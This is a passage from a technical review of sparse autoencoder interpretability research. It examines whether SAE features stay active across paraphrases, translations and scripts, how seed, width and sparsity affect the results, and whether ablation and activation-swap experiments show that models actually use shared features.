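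The real effect is probably smaller. Researchers could measure it by counting a feature as lost only if its score in the second text fell well below the threshold. This would raise both the paraphrase overlap and the floor, but it would probably raise the paraphrase overlap more, because a feature is more likely to narrowly miss the threshold when the two texts have the same content.

*Width*, the number of features in the SAE, has a clearer effect. When Karne used SAEs with about 262,000 features instead of 16,384, all the overlaps fell, but the order of the comparisons and their pattern across layers hardly changed. Karne attributes the drop to sparser activity in the wider SAE. The drop may also occur because a wider SAE can split one broad feature into several narrow ones. A feature for budgets might become separate features for government and household budgets, and two texts that shared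 the broad feature might share neither narrow one. This would lower both the floor and the paraphrase overlap, so its effect on the gap is hard to predict.

*Sparsity* is how few features are active at once. Karne also tried less sparse SAEs, which gave larger and noisier sets of active features, and again found the same order and the same pattern across layers. Some of the extra features may be common ones that nearly every text activates, which would raise the overlap even between unrelated sentences. Others may be weak features that differ even between paraphrases, which would lower the paraphrase overlap.

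The choice of layers matters more for the meaning comparison than for the wording comparison. The meaning comparison averages 0.39 but peaks at 0.57, while the wording comparison stays roughly flat across layers. Reporting only the best layer would make the features seem much less dependent on language than the average suggests. If researchers sample only a few layers, as Karne did in March, the average depends on which layers they choose.

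### A different model

Karne repeated the June test on Llama-3.1-8B, using SAEs with about 32,000 features and roughly 50 active at once. The same Serbian sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B. Llama's overlap across scripts was slightly below Gemma's overlap for the same sentence in two languages, which was 0.50.

These overlaps correspond to about 32 of 50 features shared in Llama and 19 of 22.4 in Gemma, so the two script versions share more features in Llama but a smaller proportion of them. The models also differ in size, tokenizer, SAE width and SAE training method, so the lower overlap doesn't show that Llama's representation of Serbian depends more on script.

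Karne reports that the general pattern held. Script still had the highest overlap, and the meaning comparison stayed well above its floor and peaked in the middle layers. Script's lead over wording must be narrow, though. Wording overlap stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 at every layer, so its average must be between 0.4 and script's 0.48. The gap between related and unrelated sentences seems to carry over to Llama better than the ranking of script and wording.

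### Would another SAE give the same result?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired up their features. They counted a pair as the same feature if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs shared fewer features when they were wider or had more active features, and more when they were trained for longer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found 93.3% agreement for an SAE with only 15 features.

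A paraphrase test doesn't become invalid because another SAE would learn different features, since both sentences go through the same SAE. Two SAEs with different features could still give the same average overlap. But an overlap of 0.63 describes how one SAE divides the model's activity into features, and a feature that stays active when a sentence is reworded may have no counterpart in another SAE.

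We also can't infer from the 30% figure how differently two SAEs would behave in the test. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of which features depend on the seed. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. They then compared types of SAE with the same number of features.

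| SAE type | Average number active | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (keeps every positive score) | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps a fixed number of the highest scores) | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Karne's Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, while the Llama SAEs were trained with TopK. If the GPT-2 results carry over, the Llama overlaps may depend more on the seed than the Gemma overlaps do.

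Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and responded to surface form more often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of the labels for stable ones. Common features contribute most to the floor, so it probably changes little from seed to seed. Paraphrase overlap may vary more, because rewording a sentence is likely to switch off rare features that respond to particular strings of letters. A seed that produced more of these rare features would give a lower paraphrase overlap and a smaller gap between that overlap and the floor.

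Results may vary only modestly between SAEs trained with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that one SAE's unstable features, taken together, cover much the same part of the model's activity as another's, so both sets may lose about as much under rewording. Training several SAEs with different seeds and running the same sentences through each would test this directly. Karne used one SAE for each combination of layer and settings, so the size of the variation is unknown. It probably matters little for a gap of 0.26, but it could matter for the March result at 4 billion parameters, where script led wording by only about 0.05.

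Recalculating the overlap using only stable features would also be informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, so a stability test detects something that automated interpretability scores can miss.

### Thirty sentences or three hundred

Using ten times as many sentences reduces random error by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If individual overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval for their average is about ±0.036 with 30 sentences and ±0.011 with 300. But a larger sample doesn't remove bias, such as the effect of names that every paraphrase keeps.

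Karne estimated the June intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing 300 sentences at random from the original 300, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average. Karne repeated this 10,000 times, and each interval spans the middle 95% of the averages.

An interval for the gap should come from resampling each sentence together with its paraphrase and its unrelated partner, because both overlaps involve the same original sentence. Suvorikova and colleagues take a similar approach to comparing several SAEs on the same documents. They resample whole documents and recalculate every comparison together, which preserves the correlations between comparisons. Their intervals and Karne's treat the trained SAEs as fixed, so they cover uncertainty about the documents but not about the training seed.

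Some of Karne's other results need a different kind of resampling. The *miss rate* is how often a feature fails to fire on a rewording or translation of content it fired on before, so each observation pairs a feature with a sentence. At layer 16, the main analysis had 1,072 observations from only 287 features. Because one common feature can supply many observations, treating them as independent would make the result look too certain. Karne therefore resampled whole features, keeping each feature's observations together.

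Resampling features estimates how much a result might change with other features, and resampling sentences does the same for other sentences. The choice can change whether the interval for a difference includes zero. In Serbian Cyrillic, features missed 27.2% of the paraphrases that validators had corrected and 23.9% of those they had accepted. The interval for this 3.4-point difference was 1.2 to 5.6 when Karne resampled features, but −0.7 to 7.8 when he resampled sentences. The second interval is more relevant here because validators corrected sentences, not features, and only 88 were corrected. A claim about both new features and new sentences would need to account for both kinds of variation.

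### Winning every comparison

In the March study, Karne reports that paraphrases overlapped with the originals more than unrelated sentences did in "100% of cases". Each case is an average over 30 triplets for one model, one layer and one language or script. With five models, three or four layers in each, and three versions of the text, there were between 45 and 60 cases. If the cases were independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability that all of them would favor paraphrases would be at most about 1 in 35 trillion.

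But the cases are far from independent. They all use the same 30 triplets, and the Serbian versions are translations of the English ones. Each layer starts from the previous layer's output, and the five models belong to one family. If the 30 paraphrases happened to keep too many of the original words, this could produce a win in every case.

An average can also favor the paraphrases when several individual triplets do not. In the smallest model, the average gap for Serbian Latin was about 0.10. If the gaps for individual triplets had a standard deviation of 0.1, the unrelated sentence would overlap more than the paraphrase in about 15% of them, or four or five of the 30, but the average over all 30 would still almost always favor the paraphrases. The percentage of individual triplets in which the paraphrase overlaps more would therefore be more informative than the percentage of averages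 in which it does.

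## Do single shared features behave as meaning features, and does the model use them?

In Gemma-3-27B, an English sentence shares an average of about 77% of its active features with its paraphrase. Perhaps 77% of them stay active under every rewording and the other 23% never do, or perhaps every feature has a 23% chance of switching off with each rewording. A single feature could detect harmful requests in any wording only in the first case.

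To tell whether individual features track meaning or surface form, researchers have to follow them across many sentences. They also need to check that a feature stays off when the meaning changes, because a feature that is active on every text is also active on every paraphrase, and some features fire for a word in two unrelated senses.

### Testing features against their labels

In the June study, Karne tested the Neuronpedia labels of individual features, including "Olympic athletes" and "political leaders". Such a label implies that the feature will fire on any text about that subject, in any language.

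Karne selected features at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of Gemma-3-27B that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted the features' labels, and Karne kept only those that described content. This removed a third of the labels overall and 45% at layer 53. Most of the rejected labels described surface form, such as formatting or specific tokens, even though the features had fired in two languages with different alphabets.

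Each selected feature, together with the sentence it fired on, makes one pair. Karne then checked whether the feature also fired on other versions of that sentence. The miss rate for a version c (for example, the Serbian translation) is

miss rate(c) = (pairs where the feature does not fire on version c) / (all selected pairs)

| Version tested | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
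| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |
| Unrelated Russian sentence | 76.8% | 82.1% | 96.0% | 95.1% |

At layer 53, the features look like good detectors of content in English. They missed only 7.3% of paraphrases, but about 95% of unrelated sentences. In Serbian, they missed an average of 30.1%, about four times the English rate. The miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), although the two versions contain the same words. Labels from a different model, Gemini Flash Lite, gave almost the same ratio.

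The English-Serbian comparison favors English. Claude produced the Russian paraphrases by translating the English ones, so a feature that fired on the Russian paraphrase was especially likely to also fire on the English one. Karne therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem.

The rise in Serbian misses with depth is also partly misleading. At layer 16, the selected features fire on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so some of their hits on Serbian are probably accidental. Suppose that a feature either recognizes a sentence's content or fires at its usual rate for unrelated text. Then

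share not recognized = miss rate / miss rate on unrelated sentences

Based on Karne's figures for unrelated Serbian sentences, this share stays at about 27% for Serbian Latin from layer 16 to layer 53, rises from 27% to 36% for Cyrillic, and falls from 19% to 8% for English paraphrases. The features therefore seem to become more reliable with depth in English and less reliable in Cyrillic. The estimates for layer 16 are rough because the rate for unrelated sentences there is very uncertain.

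Karne's explanation is that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English is the main language of about 40–45% of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. Russian accounts for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian online is in Latin script. Miss rates rise as these shares fall, but three languages are too few to establish the cause, and Serbian Cyrillic also needs more tokens per word.

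The Serbian miss rate was lower in larger models. At the deepest layer tested in each model, the average rate based on Gemini's labels was 54% with 1 billion parameters, 33% with 12 billion and 26% with 27 billion. The English rate stayed between 6% and 10%.

### Is the labelled concept in the sentence?

A feature's failure to fire on one version of a sentence matters most if the sentence contains the concept in the feature's label. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners whose demands were unclear, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The sentence isn't about preparing for emergencies in any language, so the feature didn't fail to detect that concept in Serbian.

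Karne checked 60 Serbian misses by hand, 15 from each layer, with a different feature for each. The label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 92% of cases. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%.

Many misses therefore reflect a wrong or incomplete label rather than a failure to detect the labelled concept. If the 58% applied to all the Serbian misses at layer 53, only about 17 of the 30 percentage points would be failures to detect that concept. The other misses still show that the feature depended on language, whatever its correct label, because it responded to something in the English and Russian versions but not in a Serbian version with the same meaning.

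The check is small, with a confidence interval from 46% to 70%, and Karne, the only judge, could see which script each feature had missed. The check also left out the hits, the sentences that the features did detect. If the labelled concept is also missing from 42% of the hits, the labels are poor predictors. If it is present in nearly all of them, the features detect their labelled concepts much more reliably than the overall miss rates suggest. Checking 60 hits in the same way would help decide between these explanations.

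### Similar texts that fail to activate a feature

Tian and colleagues tested features without using labels, which avoided the problem of bad labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a feature and asked for ten new ones like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it. About 6% of the features that scored well for interpretability had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

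The controls in the human check make it even less likely that poor imitations caused these failures. The judges saw 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature, 24 real examples, and 16 passages that the model had written for other features. They rated 96% of the real examples as indistinguishable from the feature's other examples or closely related to them, and all 16 passages for other features as weakly related or unrelated. The judges could therefore tell good matches from bad ones, yet they rated only one of the 62 failed passages as unrelated.

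The 6% probably understates the problem. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, as well as features that often stopped firing when they shortened the examples. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, only 2,061 remained. The excluded features were rarer or needed more context, so they were probably less reliable than the rest.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Wider versions also had lower sensitivity in a separate comparison of seven types of SAE. This is a drawback of wide SAEs, which researchers often prefer because their features are more specific.

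However, high sensitivity doesn't show that a feature tracks meaning. Tian and colleagues illustrate their method with a feature for watermelons, and every new passage in the illustration contains the word "watermelon", so a feature that responded only to the word would score perfectly. Testing for meaning would require passages that describe the fruit without naming it.

### Features that narrowly miss the cutoff

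In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used real paraphrases to measure sensitivity, which they defined as the probability that a feature active on a text is still active on a paraphrase. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 and SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input.

For rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Common features, which fire on at least half of all inputs, scored above 0.95 in the main comparison. But a feature that fires on most texts will also fire on most paraphrases, whatever they mean, so a high score is weak evidence that it tracks meaning.

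Huang and colleagues trace many of the losses to features that barely made the cutoff. When many features have nearly equal scores, a small change in wording can reorder them. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

They reduced the problem by adding a training objective that rewards an SAE when a text's features also rank highly on its paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features by about 9 percentage points on new texts, with little loss of reconstruction quality. The objective could make features more useful for monitoring. But if we train an SAE to keep its features under paraphrase, high paraphrase overlap is no longer independent evidence about the language model.

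The two sensitivity studies differ on what makes features unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that features are less reliable in wider SAEs and more reliable in SAEs with more active features. Huang and colleagues found that width hardly matters and that having more active features makes rare features less reliable. A likely reason is that Tian and colleagues drew most of their examples from a feature's strongest activations, which are far from any cutoff, while Huang and colleagues counted features that were barely active. The two studies also used different types and sizes of SAE.

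### When a specific feature silences a general one

A feature can also miss a paraphrase because another feature fires in its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, describes how this can happen when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The SAE may learn one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs, instead of one for each concept. This is called *feature absorption*, and it can leave gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

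Absorption happens because SAE training favors using few active features. Take the sentence "The ferry was late because of fog" and its paraphrase "Thick mist delayed the boat." Suppose the model represents "boat" with a direction b and the extra information that makes a boat a ferry with a direction f. The first sentence then contributes b + f to the model's activity, and the paraphrase contributes b. An SAE could learn separate features for b and f, and use both for the first sentence. Or it could learn a ferry feature with the direction b + f and leave the boat feature off for that sentence. Both options reconstruct the activity exactly, but the second option uses one active feature for a ferry instead of two.

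| | Separate features | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active for "ferry" | "boat", "ferry" | "ferry" |
| Active for "boat" | "boat" | "boat" |
| Jaccard overlap | 1/2 | 0 |

When absorption occurs, the only relevant shared feature does not fire on the paraphrase, even though the language model represents a boat in both sentences. This happens because of how the SAE divides the model's activity into features.

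Experiments with artificial data in *A is for Absorption* (2024) produced this pattern. The encoder for the general feature acquired a negative component of the specific one, which switched the general feature off whenever both concepts were present. In some cases, the general feature stayed on but fired weakly. A small change in wording could easily push such a weak feature below its threshold in a paraphrase test.

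Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied a related failure in which the general feature takes over from the specific ones. For example, an SAE may represent apples, bananas and pears with one feature for fruit. Suppose a text involves k specific concepts, each of which adds a distinctive part of size α to the general direction. Giving each concept its own feature costs kλ, where λ is the training penalty for one active feature. Using only the general feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα². The general feature alone is cheaper when

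λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and k = 2, concepts merge in this way when λ is above 0.5. Zhang also found structure consistent with the theory in SAEs for a small model, Pythia-160m, and this structure was stronger than in randomly assembled families of concepts. When concepts merge, a feature can pass a paraphrase test and still fail to distinguish "She bought an apple" from "She bought a banana".

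Absorption could explain some of Karne's misses. For example, an English sentence about a skier might activate a feature for Olympic athletes, while the Serbian version activates only a more general feature for sports. Karne raises the possibility that a more general feature fires instead, but leaves it to future work.

A simple check is whether a feature with a similar direction has replaced each lost one. In the ferry example, if b and f are perpendicular and equally long, the boat and ferry features have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. Counting them as a partial match would recover some of the meaning that Jaccard overlap misses.

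### Removing shared features

A feature can fire reliably on a certain meaning without affecting what the model writes. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the feature's activation and measure how the output changes.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that languages share for grammatical concepts such as plural and past tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Using sentences from 23 languages, they trained a simple classifier for each concept and language to detect the concept from the model's middle layer. They found the 32 SAE features that influenced each classifier most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

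Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the Llama classifiers' average performance to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. A fairly small group of features therefore carries most of the grammatical information the classifiers use.

This doesn't show that Llama uses the features in the same way. The researchers trained the classifiers themselves and selected features that influenced them, so some drop was almost inevitable. The test shows where the information is, but Llama might not use it there.

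A second experiment was closer to the model's normal behavior. As Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, Brinkmann and colleagues set one feature for tense, gender or number to a chosen multiple of its highest recorded activation. This often changed the grammar of the translation, for example from present to past tense, and usually left the other grammatical concepts unchanged. For some concepts, changing one feature wasn't enough. Some features that strongly affected the classifiers also had less effect on the translations.

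Forcing a feature to an unusually high value shows that the model can respond to it, but not that the model normally depends on it. Removing the feature during normal use is a better test. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tried this with features for people's names in GPT-2, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. When the correct answer was the name a feature represented, removing that feature reduced the model's preference for the name by an average of 0.67 logits (the model's raw scores). Removing it had almost no effect otherwise. GPT-2 was still correct on 98% of the prompts when 15 of these features were removed at once, so the model had other ways to reach the answer.

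### Swapping the question, the word and the language

Moving features from one language into another gives more direct evidence that the model uses them in both. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

| Features replaced | Features inserted | Result |
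|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence. Features taken from English prompts had the right effect when inserted in French and Chinese, so the rest of the model must respond to them in a similar way in all three languages, which overlap alone could not show.

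However, a feature can be active without having much influence. The three simplified diagrams of how the model reached its answer leave out features with little influence, and only 10 of the 20 multilingual features active for all three prompts appeared in all three diagrams.

The swap from "opposite" to "synonym" also needed an unnaturally strong intervention. The experiment used six times the normal activation, and the swap began to work at about four times in all three languages. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples that their method explained well, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also found that the shared features for "large" often act more directly on English words than on words in other languages, so a shared feature doesn't necessarily have the same influence in every language.

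### Do features found in every language affect translation?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested a larger group of shared features. They looked for features that help a model begin a translation, using four combinations of source, target and instruction language. One combination, Chinese to Japanese with Chinese instructions, used no English. They found 22 features that appeared in all four combinations in Gemma 2 2B and, by coincidence, 22 in Gemma 3 4B.

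They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero, and measured the change in translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when set to zero. Only one feature in each model clearly did both. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the original four combinations, and raised it in all 23 combinations they eventually tried. Doubling the Gemma 3 feature raised the score in 22 of the 23, but by less.

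Nguyen and colleagues conclude that finding a feature in several languages can greatly overstate how far its effects carry over. This is a fair warning, but the models may still use the 21 features that failed the test. Removing one of these from Gemma 3 lowered the translation score by 10.5 to 19.7 points, far more than removing the feature that passed. The first feature failed because doubling it also made translations worse. The model clearly depends on this feature at roughly its normal strength, even if the feature isn't a simple switch for translation. Other features may have seemed unimportant because the model had alternatives, as GPT-2 did in the names experiment.

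Models can also use features that two languages or scripts don't share. Verma and colleagues found that changing neurons associated with only one script often affected a model's predictions more than changing neurons shared by both.

### Same features, different values

Two texts can activate the same feature at different strengths, which Jaccard overlap ignores. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether these activations are interchangeable. Five models solved the same school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers then replaced the activations of features that were active for the same problem in two languages, substituting the values from one language for those in the other.

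They measured how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities using *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They divided the change by the number of shared features, so a lower result means the shared features are more interchangeable.

Bogdanov and Huang compared an ordinary SAE with a *geometry-invariant SAE* (GI-SAE) at each layer. The GI-SAE has an extra training objective that rewards similar feature activations for solutions to the same problem, whatever the language. It made activations more similar across languages at nearly every layer. If similar activations were interchangeable, swapping them should also have become less disruptive.

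| Model | Shared features, ordinary SAE | Shared features, GI-SAE | Layers where GI-SAE made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0 of 16 |

The expected improvement appeared throughout the Qwen models but not in the others. At layer 17 of Llama, for example, the GI-SAE raised the proportion of shared features from 6.1% to 9.2%, but swapping became more than three times as disruptive per feature. Features can therefore become less interchangeable even as overlap increases.

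Results from Gemma show why high feature overlap should be compared with a baseline from unrelated inputs. With the ordinary SAE, two languages shared about 90% of their active features, yet swapping the activations at layer 15 changed the model's most likely next token 63% of the time. When Bogdanov and Huang swapped in activations from a different math problem at one layer, the swap was no more disruptive than with the same problem. They attribute this to Gemma sharing about 90% of its features across problems. Most of this overlap is therefore weak evidence about the content of a particular problem.

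Across all five models, the same control gave a more favorable result. Activations from the same problem in another language were less disruptive than those from a different problem in 12 of 14 comparisons, and less disruptive than randomly rearranged activations in 13 of 14. At least some shared features evidently carry problem-specific information that the model can use in another language. But many of the most consistently shared features mark general points in a solution, such as the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces the answer.

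A disruptive swap doesn't prove that a feature has a different meaning in each language, because the feature might represent the same concept but normally fire more strongly in one language. The models also wrote their solutions independently, so the same position in two solutions could correspond to different steps. Bogdanov and Huang used only one solution per problem in each language, so they could not separate the effect of language from the ordinary difference between two solutions.

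Swapping activations between a sentence and its paraphrase would avoid much of this difficulty, because the two make the same claim and can be in the same language. Karne's 300 triplets contain suitable pairs, and their unrelated sentences could serve as the control. If swapping in activations from the paraphrase changed the model's predictions much less than swapping in activations from the unrelated sentence, the shared features would have passed a test of how the model uses them as well as of when they fire.
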